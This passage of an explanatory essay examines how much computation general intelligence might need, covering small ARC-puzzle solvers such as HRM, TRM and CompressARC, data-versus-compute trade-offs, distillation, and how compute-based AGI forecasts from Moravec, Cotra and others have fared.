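The real delay may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for specific benchmarks. A small model also has less room for obscure facts, and better training doesn't seem to let it hold more of them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were 4 months behind the best closed ones. That figure includes models far too large to run on a gaming card.

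Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in Epoch's comparison, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each fragment of text. In July 2025 it scored 53 on a combined index of benchmarks, against 52 for OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. At three fragments a second, it would use as much computation as the small core Karpathy proposed, and less than a fiftieth as much as GPT-3 at the same speed. But it reached that score by writing out its reasoning, often at great length. To answer as quickly as a person, it might have to produce hundreds of fragments a second, which would take more computation than GPT-3 uses to produce three.

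The short delay makes Byrnes's claim about a single gaming card more plausible. If the first generally intelligent system ran in a data centre, a much smaller system might follow fairly soon. But none of the systems in Epoch's comparison was generally intelligent, so the delay doesn't show that such a system could fit on a card.

### How much further software could go

Forethought tried to estimate the total room for improvement in software, and concluded in March 2025 that training could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient. Its estimate has three steps:

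1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 1e24 FLOP.
2. If OpenAI's training runs kept growing as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more than a person.
3. People are far from the best possible learners, so another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude should be available.

The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The first step uses one figure from estimates that range from 6e22 to 1e26 FLOP, and it leaves out the computation needed to find a design that can learn as well as a newborn.

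The second step depends on a projection made before GPT-6 existed, and it assumes that GPT-6 would be about as capable as one educated person. If GPT-6 had far broader knowledge than any person, some of the extra computation would have gone into that knowledge and wouldn't count as waste. Starting from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP instead would leave a gap of about 7 to 13 orders of magnitude to the limit. The starting point doesn't affect the limit itself, which depends on the first and third steps and lies between 1e14 and 1e20 FLOP.

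The third step matters most and has the least support. Forethought takes the range from a paper by Davidson and Houlden, who argue that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that they could learn from much better material, and that evolution had to build brains from living cells without planning ahead. Each reason is sensible, but the size of the gain is a guess. If a person did 10,000 hours of serious study in 30 years, that would be about 4 percent of the time, so a learner that did nothing but study would save a factor of about 26, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. The rest of the gain would have to come from better material and better learning methods.

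The estimate is compatible with the amount of information a person takes in. At Zheng and Meister's rate, a 20-year-old has taken in about half a gigabyte, or 4 billion bits. The midpoint of 1e17 FLOP would allow 25 million operations per bit, and even 1e14 would allow 25,000. But this shows only that a learner would have enough computation to process the information, and nobody has shown how it could learn from it with so little.

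A single RTX 4090 at full speed could perform 1e17 operations in about 20 minutes. A 1995 Pentium would need about 215 years. At the optimistic end of Forethought's range, the Pentium could finish the training in 79 days, and at the pessimistic end it would need about 215,000 years.

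## Experiments with very small systems

In 2025 two researchers trained a tiny neural network from scratch on one puzzle at a time, spending about 20 minutes on each with a gaming graphics card. It solved about one puzzle in five.

### The ARC puzzles

The puzzle came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. He argued that researchers should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how well it performs one task.

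Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to shrink the big object and give it the colour of some scattered dots. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell has to be right.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests based on the puzzles, people take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the original set, ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside. This makes them a good place to look for intelligence that needs little computation, because a small program doesn't fail just because it can't store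 much knowledge.

### Three small networks

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, or HRM. It has 27 million parameters; GPT-3 has about 6,500 times as many. A slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module take turns updating the network's internal state and produce a draft answer. The network then either stops or works on the draft again. HRM learned from 960 puzzles and many copies of them with the grids rotated, reflected or recoloured.

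HRM's developers reported 41 percent on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports 32 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which it calls impressive for such a small model, and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps a current answer and working notes, and uses each to improve the other. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that it scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, higher than large models such as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the developer's own figures, and they may not hold on hidden puzzles, where HRM's score fell by nine points. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a later design with only 2 million parameters.

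A network with few parameters can still do a lot of arithmetic, because it can use each parameter many times. In the ARC settings that *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* lists for TRM, the network updates its notes four times and its answer once, repeats this three times, and does up to 16 such rounds. That makes 240 runs of the network. With two operations per parameter for each of the 900 cells in a full-sized grid, one answer takes roughly

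2 × 7,000,000 × 900 × 240 ≈ 3e12 FLOP

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses about 3e12 FLOP to answer a puzzle once, which is about as much as GPT-3 uses to produce nine tokens. A 66-megahertz Pentium would need more than two days to do the same computation. TRM also answers many altered copies of the puzzle, each of which takes another 3e12 FLOP, and chooses its final answer by majority vote. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) identifies this procedure as one source of TRM's score.

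The smallest of the three, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) did not train it before it saw the puzzle it had to solve. It solved 20 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

| System | Parameters | Puzzles it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 960 | 41% (developers), 32% (hidden puzzles) | 2% (hidden puzzles) |
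| TRM | 7 million | about 1,000 | 45% (developer) | 8% (developer) |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | only the one it is solving | 20% (developers) | – |

### How CompressARC solves a puzzle

CompressARC searches for a short description of the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity. If a short program can print all the known grids, it probably encodes the rule, so what it prints for the missing grid is a good guess at the answer.

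Searching through all short programs would take far too long. Liao and Gu instead use a neural network that turns a set of random numbers into a complete puzzle. Training adjusts the network and the random numbers to reduce the sum of two lengths:

bits needed to specify the numbers + bits needed to correct errors in the known grids

The unknown grid adds nothing to the second length, so the network can fill it in with any colours. Specifying the colour of every cell separately makes the first length large, whereas a single pattern that produces all the colours takes far fewer bits.

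In a puzzle that Liao and Gu call "Color the Boxes", light blue lines divide each grid into nine boxes. The solver has to make the corner boxes black and the middle one magenta. The other four boxes get a colour that depends on their direction from the middle: red for up, blue for down, green for right and yellow for left.

After 50 training steps, CompressARC copies the light blue lines into its answer but colours the rest almost at random. By step 150 neighbouring cells tend to have similar colours, as they do in the examples. By step 200 the patches of colour are larger and stop at the lines, and black has appeared in the corners. By step 350 the boxes on each side have the right colours, though the edges are untidy and the middle is still unclear. By step 1,500 the answer is nearly always correct.

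Liao and Gu then found that only four of the network's original 18 tables of numbers still held information. These included the positions of the dividing lines and a table that matched directions to colours, which is close to how a person might write down the rule. The result depends partly on luck, because in some repeat runs one of the four tables emptied and the network typically failed to recover.

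*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the full 2,000 steps take about 20 minutes on one RTX 4070 graphics card. At the card's top speed of about 2.9e13 FLOP/s, that is at most 3.5e16 FLOP for one puzzle. A 1995 Pentium might need 75 years for the same computation. If a person's brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s, the person uses nearly as much, 3e16 FLOP, in the 30 seconds an average puzzle takes, but also draws on years of experience.

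Most of CompressARC's ability seems to come from what its designers built in, combined with its search for a short description. Liao and Gu built it so that rotating a grid or swapping its colours changes the answer in the same way, and they gave it special operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They used the public training puzzles to improve this design, and CompressARC solves 34.75 percent of those puzzles. They also tested a standard image-processing network that, like CompressARC, trained only on the example pairs of the puzzle it was solving. That network solved 0.75 percent of the evaluation puzzles.

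### Which parts of HRM did the work

HRM's developers credited its success to its brain-inspired planner and worker. ARC Prize tested this by replacing both with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and keeping everything else the same. Without tuning, the Transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, and some of the difference may be because HRM uses more computation.

Revision mattered much more. A single revision raised the network's score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score from one round. Most of this benefit came from training the network to revise. A network trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher even if limited to one round when answering.

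HRM had been trained on the example pairs, but not the answers, of all 400 evaluation puzzles, and on 560 other puzzles. When ARC Prize also tested it without the other 560 in its training, the score fell only from 41 to 31 percent. So HRM had learned most of what it needed from the puzzles it was tested on, and ARC Prize concluded that HRM's method was fundamentally similar to CompressARC's. In both methods, training encodes a small program for a particular puzzle in the network's parameters.

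A more serious limitation is that HRM doesn't receive the example pairs when it answers a puzzle. Its input is the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, and it must have learned in training which rule goes with that label. Somebody who gave it a new puzzle would therefore have to train it again, whereas a person who had learned to solve 960 of these puzzles could start on the next one right away.

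### Large models on the same puzzles

TRM's lead over large language models did not last. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved 37.6 percent of ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54 percent at $30 per puzzle by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its solutions. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5 percent.

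Some of this may come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers trained their best models on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, whether or not they meant to. It noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct number code for ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones. The model then needs to adapt much less to solve a real ARC puzzle. A high score would still show that the model can solve the puzzles, but it would be a poorer measure of how efficiently the model learns something new.

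Costs are hard to compare for similar reasons. The winner of the 2025 contest, a team from Nvidia, scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of 4 billion parameters. ARC Prize puts its cost at $0.20 per puzzle, while HRM, with fewer than a hundredth as many parameters, cost $1.68. But HRM's figure includes all of its training, while the Nvidia team's leaves out the original training of its language model and the work of generating artificial puzzles.

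### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come with no instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many moves the player takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the agent StochasticGoose won the preview contest in the summer of 2025 with a score of 12.58 percent. It used a small image-processing network to learn which moves change the picture, and tried those more often. The three listed entries that used language models scored between 3.7 and 8 percent. All of these were contestants' own systems, so the contest doesn't show how the best large models would have done by themselves. StochasticGoose also needed 255,964 moves to complete 18 levels, and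 ARC Prize admitted that some of the games had been too easy to beat by trying things at random.

The full test came out in March 2026 with games that are harder to win by chance. It also squares the penalty for wasted moves, so a player that takes ten times as many moves as a person scores 1 percent for that level. The best frontier model scored 0.50 percent. That score can't be compared directly with StochasticGoose's 12.58 percent, because both the games and the scoring changed.

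Large models then improved quickly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent with the same standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's method of preserving the model's reasoning between moves. The team behind StochasticGoose also changed its approach, and ARC Prize describes its prize-winning 2026 entry as a 27-billion-parameter language model running on local hardware. The team credited its gains to better models and the ability to handle images, and found that hand-made tools hurt performance.

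Astra learned from very little experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels when OpenAI's harness preserved its reasoning. But the run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per attempt before bonuses. ARC Prize defines intelligence as efficiency, but its score measures only the number of moves, and a model can do any amount of computation between moves.

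### Saving data by using more computation

A learner can often make up for a shortage of examples by doing more work on each one. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough rate of exchange for language. Start with a model whose size and training text make the best use of its computation. A model with ten times as many parameters should reach the same loss with 3.5 times less text. Since training computation is proportional to parameters times text, the larger model uses

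10 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 2.9 times the computation

Even an infinitely large model would need about a seventh of the text, because more parameters can't supply information that the text doesn't contain.

The formula assumes that the larger model doesn't memorize its smaller text, but memorization is a danger in practice. Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They limited themselves to 200 million fragments of text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation. Larger models and more passes through the text lowered the loss at first, then raised it. They prevented this by penalizing large parameter values about 30 times as strongly as usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, since different models make different mistakes.

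Together, these methods could match the ordinary approach with about a fifth of the data. That figure is an extrapolation to ever larger models and ever more of them, so it assumes unlimited computation.

In BabyLM, a yearly contest, entrants train a language model on no more than 100 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters by early adolescence. GPT-3 trained on about 2,000 times as many. The 2024 winner combined two training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. But the organisers found that entries that used more computation generally did better. Teams could use more by going over the same words many more times, which children can't do with a conversation. For 2025 the organisers limited the amount of training, and reported that the best entries tended to use new training tasks and network designs.

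Developers who have plenty of text usually make the opposite trade and use more data to save computation, because a model learns more from a new page than from a tenth reading of an old one. The amount of data a system needs is therefore a poor guide to the computation it needs. CompressARC used the least possible data, a single puzzle, and still took 20 minutes on a graphics card.

On Byrnes's figures, a child's brain seems to need only a fifth of GPT-3's training computation and a tiny fraction of its text for 20 years of learning. None of these experiments comes close to that combination, except on very narrow tasks.

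### Learning from a larger model

The 2025 BabyLM contest also had a track in which small "student" models could learn from a larger teacher, much as in distillation.

A teacher's output contains more information than ordinary text. After the words "she poured the milk into the", a book gives only the word its writer chose, perhaps "bowl", while a teacher can give the probability of every possible next word, including "glass", "jug" and "piano". The student learns from one sentence which words are sensible and which are absurd, instead of needing many sentences to work it out.

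Kim and colleagues used distillation to make their method practical. They trained a single student model on the combined predictions of a group of models. The student was one-eighth the size of the group and kept 83 percent of the benefit of using a group.

Distillation proves that a model of the student's size can have the ability, so it gives an upper bound on the compute needed to run such a model. The corresponding bound on training compute is higher because it must include training the teacher. Suppose a teacher takes 1e25 FLOP to train and its student takes 3 percent of that. The first student then takes 1.03e25 FLOP in total. A second student takes only another 3e23 FLOP, because the teacher already exists.

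A company that answers millions of questions a day saves a lot of money by using the student model. Someone with no teacher model and only 3e23 FLOP learns that a good small model exists, but not how to train one.

### What would count as evidence

A small program must be able to do many different kinds of work to be good evidence that general intelligence needs little computation. HRM's design can learn Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles, but *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) used separately trained versions for Sudoku and mazes and fine-tuned another for ARC. A fairer test would use a single program and include reading, conversation, planning and learning an unfamiliar subject.

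The tasks would also have to be new to the program and to its designers. While preparing ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. On one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 percent to 97.1 percent. On another, Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent with or without the harness. The researchers had found methods that worked for some kinds of game but not all. The examiners would therefore have to choose the tasks after the designers had finished, and nobody could retrain or adjust the program afterwards.

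Design work is the hardest thing to count. In 2026 Unizen AI, a Swedish company, announced that its system had beaten frontier models on 60 scientific research tasks while running on a laptop for an estimated $0.20. The company scored the system itself, using the test's public scoring program. The system uses no language model while working. It solves each task with a mathematical model built for that task, without reading the task's guidance. The $0.20 covers electricity and wear on the laptop, but not the work of building the 60 mathematical models.

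As a rough calculation, if designing CompressARC took one person 2,000 hours and a brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, the designer's brain did the equivalent of about 7e21 FLOP. Running CompressARC on all 400 public evaluation puzzles takes at most 1.4e19 FLOP, about 500 times less. Contest results leave out even more of the work that goes into design. The 2025 ARC contest drew 15,154 entries, and the winner's cost of $0.20 per puzzle doesn't include the entries that failed.

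Design work is done only once, so its importance depends on how widely people can use the result. The 2,000 hours would be little time to spend on a program that could then learn any job, but they are most of the total effort for a program that solves a fifth of one set of puzzles.

Which computation to count also depends on the claim. To test Yudkowsky's guess about a 1995 home computer, researchers would only need to run the finished program on one, however much computation it took to find. To test a claim that machines can learn with little computation, they would need to count all the training, including the training of any teacher model. Suppose a data centre spent 1e27 FLOP searching and found a program that passed every test on an old Pentium. Yudkowsky's guess would be right, but the result would not show that anyone could find such a program without a data centre.

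## Forecasts that assumed a compute requirement, and how they fared

For almost forty years, forecasters have tried to date human-level AI by working out when people will have enough computation for it. They estimate how much a human-level system needs, project how fast the available amount will grow, and read off the year in which the two meet. If the requirement is R, the amount available today is C, and that amount grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

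log(R/C) ÷ log(g) years

If a human-level system needs a million times more computation than anyone has, and the amount available doubles every year, the wait is about 20 years. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the wait grows by only 3.3 years, so a rough guess at the requirement can still give a useful date. The growth rate matters more, because tripling the available computation each year instead of doubling it cuts the wait from 20 years to less than 13.

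### Moravec and the computers of 2010

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 1e13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and strong AI to arrive at around the same time. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec defend the date by pointing out that an error of three orders of magnitude would move it by only ten years.

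The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. Yudkowsky gives 2008 as the year supercomputers reached 1e13, but Japan's Earth Simulator was already running at more than 3e13 FLOP/s in 2002. The predicted intelligence did not arrive in 2010 or soon after.

Moravec had identified one obstacle himself by 1998. AI researchers mostly didn't have the fastest computers, which cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec asked why anyone would use one to imitate a single person when millions of people were available cheaply.

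The forecast also left out learning. A machine that only matches the brain's speed needs 30 years to work through a 30-year upbringing. This was easier to overlook in 1988, when programmers wrote a chess program, adjusted it a little and ran it, with no long training phase. Researchers of the time would not have known how to use more computation even if they'd had it. Yudkowsky recalls that the winning entry in a 2007 Netflix contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to turn much more computation into one better model.

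Yudkowsky also suggests a test Moravec could have run at the time. If matching a brain's computation were nearly enough to match its abilities, the supercomputers of 1988 should have rivalled spiders at seeing and moving, but they did not.

In 1998 Moravec raised his figure for the brain to 1e14 instructions per second and expected a machine that fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. The RTX 4090, which performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s, went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, which is less than $1,000 in 1998 dollars. The comparison is loose because instructions and FLOP are different units, but his hardware forecast was again very good, although nobody has yet written a program that makes such a card think like a person.

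### Cotra's anchors

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, rather than to run it, and forecast when somebody could afford the training. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra made several estimates from biological comparisons, or anchors, and combined them in a weighted average.

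Her lowest anchor was the computation in one human lifetime of learning, about 1e24 FLOP before she adjusted it upwards. The highest was all the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that led to us, more than 1e40 FLOP. According to Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that calculation counted only nematode worms because the other animals added a negligible amount.

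The anchors in between describe a neural network about as large as a brain. In a simplified version, the network uses 1e16 FLOP per second of experience, and training takes 1e13 updates. How much experience each update needs depends on how long it takes to find out whether an action worked. The result is immediate when predicting the next word, but might take a year when running a company.

| Experience needed for each update | Training computation |
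|---|---|
| One second | 1e29 FLOP |
| One hour | 4e32 FLOP |
| One week | 6e34 FLOP |
| One year | 3e36 FLOP |

Even the first row is 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Cotra then projected the price of computation, the amount companies would spend, and algorithmic progress. For algorithmic progress, she relied mainly on the study of image recognition that found a 44-fold gain in seven years, which means the required computation halved about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because she reasoned that researchers could tune an image classifier directly against a clear test but couldn't do that for a transformative system that didn't exist yet. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

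Her median date was in the early 2050s. Accounts of it range from 2050 to 2053.

### Whether a new method would void the calculation

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. He argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the first general intelligence will use computation in a way that her model doesn't describe. Researchers are always looking for a method that needs less computation, he argues, and three decades is long enough to find one. In his view, a rate of algorithmic progress doesn't capture this, because a new method is more than a faster version of the old one.

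He tests the idea against past systems. If better algorithms only halve the compute requirement every two years or so, then the methods of 2017, without the Transformer, should have matched GPT-2 with about twice the computation, and the methods of 2006 should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much as AlphaGo used. He finds both conclusions absurd. The later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support him, since the Transformer's advantage over an older type of network grew with scale.

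He gave mixture-of-experts models as an example of a modest advance that could ruin Cotra's calculation if it worked well enough. Developers have since adopted them widely, but Gundlach and colleagues credit them with only about a factor of two, which fits comfortably within a steady rate of progress.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra had estimated when one very expensive route would become affordable, without assuming that deep learning would be the method. He argued that somebody would probably have taken that route or a cheaper one by then, so the date was a soft upper bound, and a new method could only make general intelligence arrive sooner. Cotra had written that her model probably gave too high a chance of arrival in the near future, when data and testing might hold developers back, and too low a chance in the 2070s, by which time they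 might well have found a different path.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. A compute-heavy route gives an upper bound on the compute needed only if it works, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design, with decades of further innovation, would probably succeed. He doubted that a new paradigm would take over by 2040, because neural networks had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He also would not bet that an AGI developed in the coming decades would be well over 100 times as efficient as the brain.

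Karnofsky has so far been closer to right about scaling. GPT-5 scores far above GPT-4 on the common scale of Ho and colleagues. But developers have also changed how they train such models, so Yudkowsky's prediction about the exact GPT design is still hard to judge. Yudkowsky looks closer on dates, because he thought Cotra's were too late, while Karnofsky's own median was around 2060.

Yudkowsky also complained that forecasters always seem to put AI about thirty years away. Karnofsky answered that this is a weak objection if "a few decades" was roughly right all along. He counted Moravec's forecast as a success of sorts. Most people in 1988 would have said human-level AI was too remote to think about, and he thought Moravec's guess of 2010 to 2020 would look much better than that if the real date was a few decades later.

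### The forecast six years later

Alexander's retrospective uses a 2025 review by John Crox to compare the growth rates Cotra assumed with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold the forecast had assumed.

Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's rate amounts to a gain of about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch estimates threefold. She was close on spending and the price of computation, but did not account for companies making each training run longer.

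Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant rate, covering it would take

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, that gives about 2042 or 2032. Cotra's full model gave a date later than 2042, partly because it assumed that spending could not keep growing so quickly. The corrected date of 2030 in Astral Codex Ten comes from Tom Davidson's related 2023 model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research. That model's median was 2043 with its original growth rates.

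The choice of anchors mattered much less. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the one based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about three years.

The success is partial. Nobody can check a forecast of 2030 in 2026, and Alexander's evidence for the corrected date is that it matches what well-informed people now expect. Some of them probably used similar models to form their expectations. The threefold rate for algorithms is also uncertain, and some of the gain may appear only at large scale. Cotra's model gave dates as early as today's typical forecast less than a 10 percent chance. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated rates such as algorithmic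 progress as single numbers instead of ranges.

Alexander finds no paradigm shift since 2020. He sees one relevant change in the trends, around 2024, when models began to do much more computation while answering, but he doesn't think it was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. He adds that Yudkowsky's broader argument held up. Yudkowsky expected AI before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or somebody would find something better, and so far deep learning seems to be succeeding sooner.

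This is good evidence that progress along the compute-heavy route has been fairly smooth, but it is little evidence about whether a route needing far less compute exists. If a 1995 home computer were enough to run a general intelligence, the world's computers would have passed the requirement decades ago, and the formula would give a date in the past. The real date would then depend only on when somebody worked out the program, and trends in hardware and spending don't measure that.

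### A forecast of less than 1 percent

The same kind of reasoning can make AI look very distant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between roughly 10 and 45 percent. They required machines that could do nearly all valuable work for no more than $25 an hour, including physical work with robot bodies. They listed ten necessary steps, estimated the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplied:

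0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a 16 percent chance, the lowest of its estimates, that AGI becomes cheap enough to run. It puts the brain at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. In 2023, an Nvidia H100 performed about 1e15 useful FLOP/s and cost perhaps $2.50 an hour at large scale, so matching a brain would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. The paper expects hardware to become 10 to 100 times cheaper by 2043, which leaves at least three orders of magnitude to come from better software. If human-cost AGI does exist by then, the paper gives a chance of over 99 percent that the reason will be a program that needs far less computation than a brain.

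Their figure for the brain is at least a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's main range. They multiply by 1,000 because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, and by another 100 because a neuron computes even when it doesn't fire. But Carlsmith had already separately counted the work of deciding when each neuron fires, and his total was still at most 1e17. The argument for extra complexity relies mainly on the network of Beniaguev and colleagues, which gives only an upper bound.

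They didn't rely on the brain figure alone. They spread their estimate for AGI evenly over ten ranges, from 1e16 FLOP/s or less to 1e25 or more, with a 10 percent chance for each. The bottom range supplies nearly two-thirds of the 16 percent. Someone who finds Carlsmith more convincing might give that range 60 percent, which would raise the chance of cheap running to about 61 percent. The effect on the final answer is smaller than one might expect:

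| Assumption | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.4% |
| 60 percent chance that 1e16 FLOP/s or less is enough | 1.5% |
| Running cost certain to be low enough | 2.5% |
| Running cost and the supply of chips and power both certain to be no obstacle | 5.4% |

Even with a program that ran on a home computer, the chance would be about 5 percent, because the other steps, such as making cheap robots and avoiding war and regulation, could still fail. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

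The forecast's treatment of software has held up worst since 2023. It included a yearly rate of improvement for hardware but none for software, for which it used only a flat spread of possible compute requirements. The computation needed to run a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year, in addition to any fall in chip prices. At that rate, a reduction of five orders of magnitude would take ten or eleven years. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched a leading model of late 2024 on a set of benchmarks. Even at 300 tokens a second, it would need only about 2e12 FLOP/s, tens of millions of times less than the forecast's figure for a brain.

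Benchmarks cover a small part of human work, so this doesn't show that 1e16 is enough for all of it. Also, the measured gains come from reducing the compute needed for existing abilities. If the first AGI appeared in 2040, three years at the same rate would reduce the compute it needs only about 27-fold.

Their training estimate of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP hasn't really been tested, because the largest runs are still well below it. If training compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, a run six years after Grok 4 would reach 1e30 FLOP. They put the cost of such a run at about $700 billion in 2023, which would fall to roughly $100 billion by 2031 at the rate of hardware improvement they assumed.

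### How newer forecasts treat the requirement

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy, building on the approach of Moravec and Cotra. Its users choose T, the effective compute needed to train systems that can do essentially every task people do. They also choose how far below T, in orders of magnitude, automation starts to spread. Between that point and T, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks.

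Suppose T, the computation needed to automate every task, is 1e36, automation starts to spread at 1e30, and machines already do 10 percent of tasks. Each tenfold increase in computation then automates another 15 percent of tasks, so the share reaches 55 percent at 1e33. If T were 1e33, that much computation would automate every task.

An optional part of *GATE* lets investors start out unsure how much computation automation takes and learn from what they observe. The model still represents all algorithmic progress as a single multiplier that grows with research spending. To study the sudden discovery of an efficient method, a user would have to lower T by hand.

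Other forecasters extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, without assuming a compute requirement. The research group METR measures that length by the time a skilled person would need. A forecaster can extend the trend to whatever length seems sufficient. The AI Futures team, for example, guessed that AI would start to significantly speed up its own development once it could handle tasks that take such a person a few weeks to a few months.

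Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month takes a little over four doublings. That would take about two and a half years at METR's long-run rate of one doubling about every seven months, or a year and a half at the more recent rate of one about every four months. METR warns that its tests can't reliably measure tasks longer than about 16 hours, so most of this extrapolation lies beyond the data.

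Forecasts of this kind don't depend on an estimate of the brain's computation, but they still depend on computation, because the trend they extend comes from years in which developers used several times more of it each year. If spending stalled, the trend would probably slow. An efficient new method would bend the trend suddenly, and the bend could not be predicted from the earlier data points.

### Allowing for a sudden efficient method

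Cotra distinguished steady progress from a breakthrough that turns an impossible training task into a feasible one. A forecaster who doesn't know what such a breakthrough would look like can still include it by assigning it a small probability each year.

Take a forecaster who expects the expensive route to succeed around 2036, with a 10 percent chance by 2032 and 90 percent by 2040. Now add a 2 percent chance each year, starting in 2027, that somebody finds a method that works on existing computers. If F is the chance that the expensive route has succeeded after n years, the combined chance is

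1 − (1 − F) × 0.98ⁿ

Yudkowsky's objection suggests also allowing for the possibility that the expensive route never works. The last column uses a 20 percent chance of such failure, so F becomes 0.8 × F.

| By the end of | Expensive route only | With a possible breakthrough | Expensive route may also fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 2032 | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 2036 | 50% | 59% | 51% |
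| 2040 | 90% | 92% | 79% |
| 2050 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The possible breakthrough adds a chance of very early success, which the original forecast ruled out, and the possible failure adds a chance of a long delay. The median in the last column is still 2036, but the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles has grown from 2032–2040 to roughly 2030–2061.

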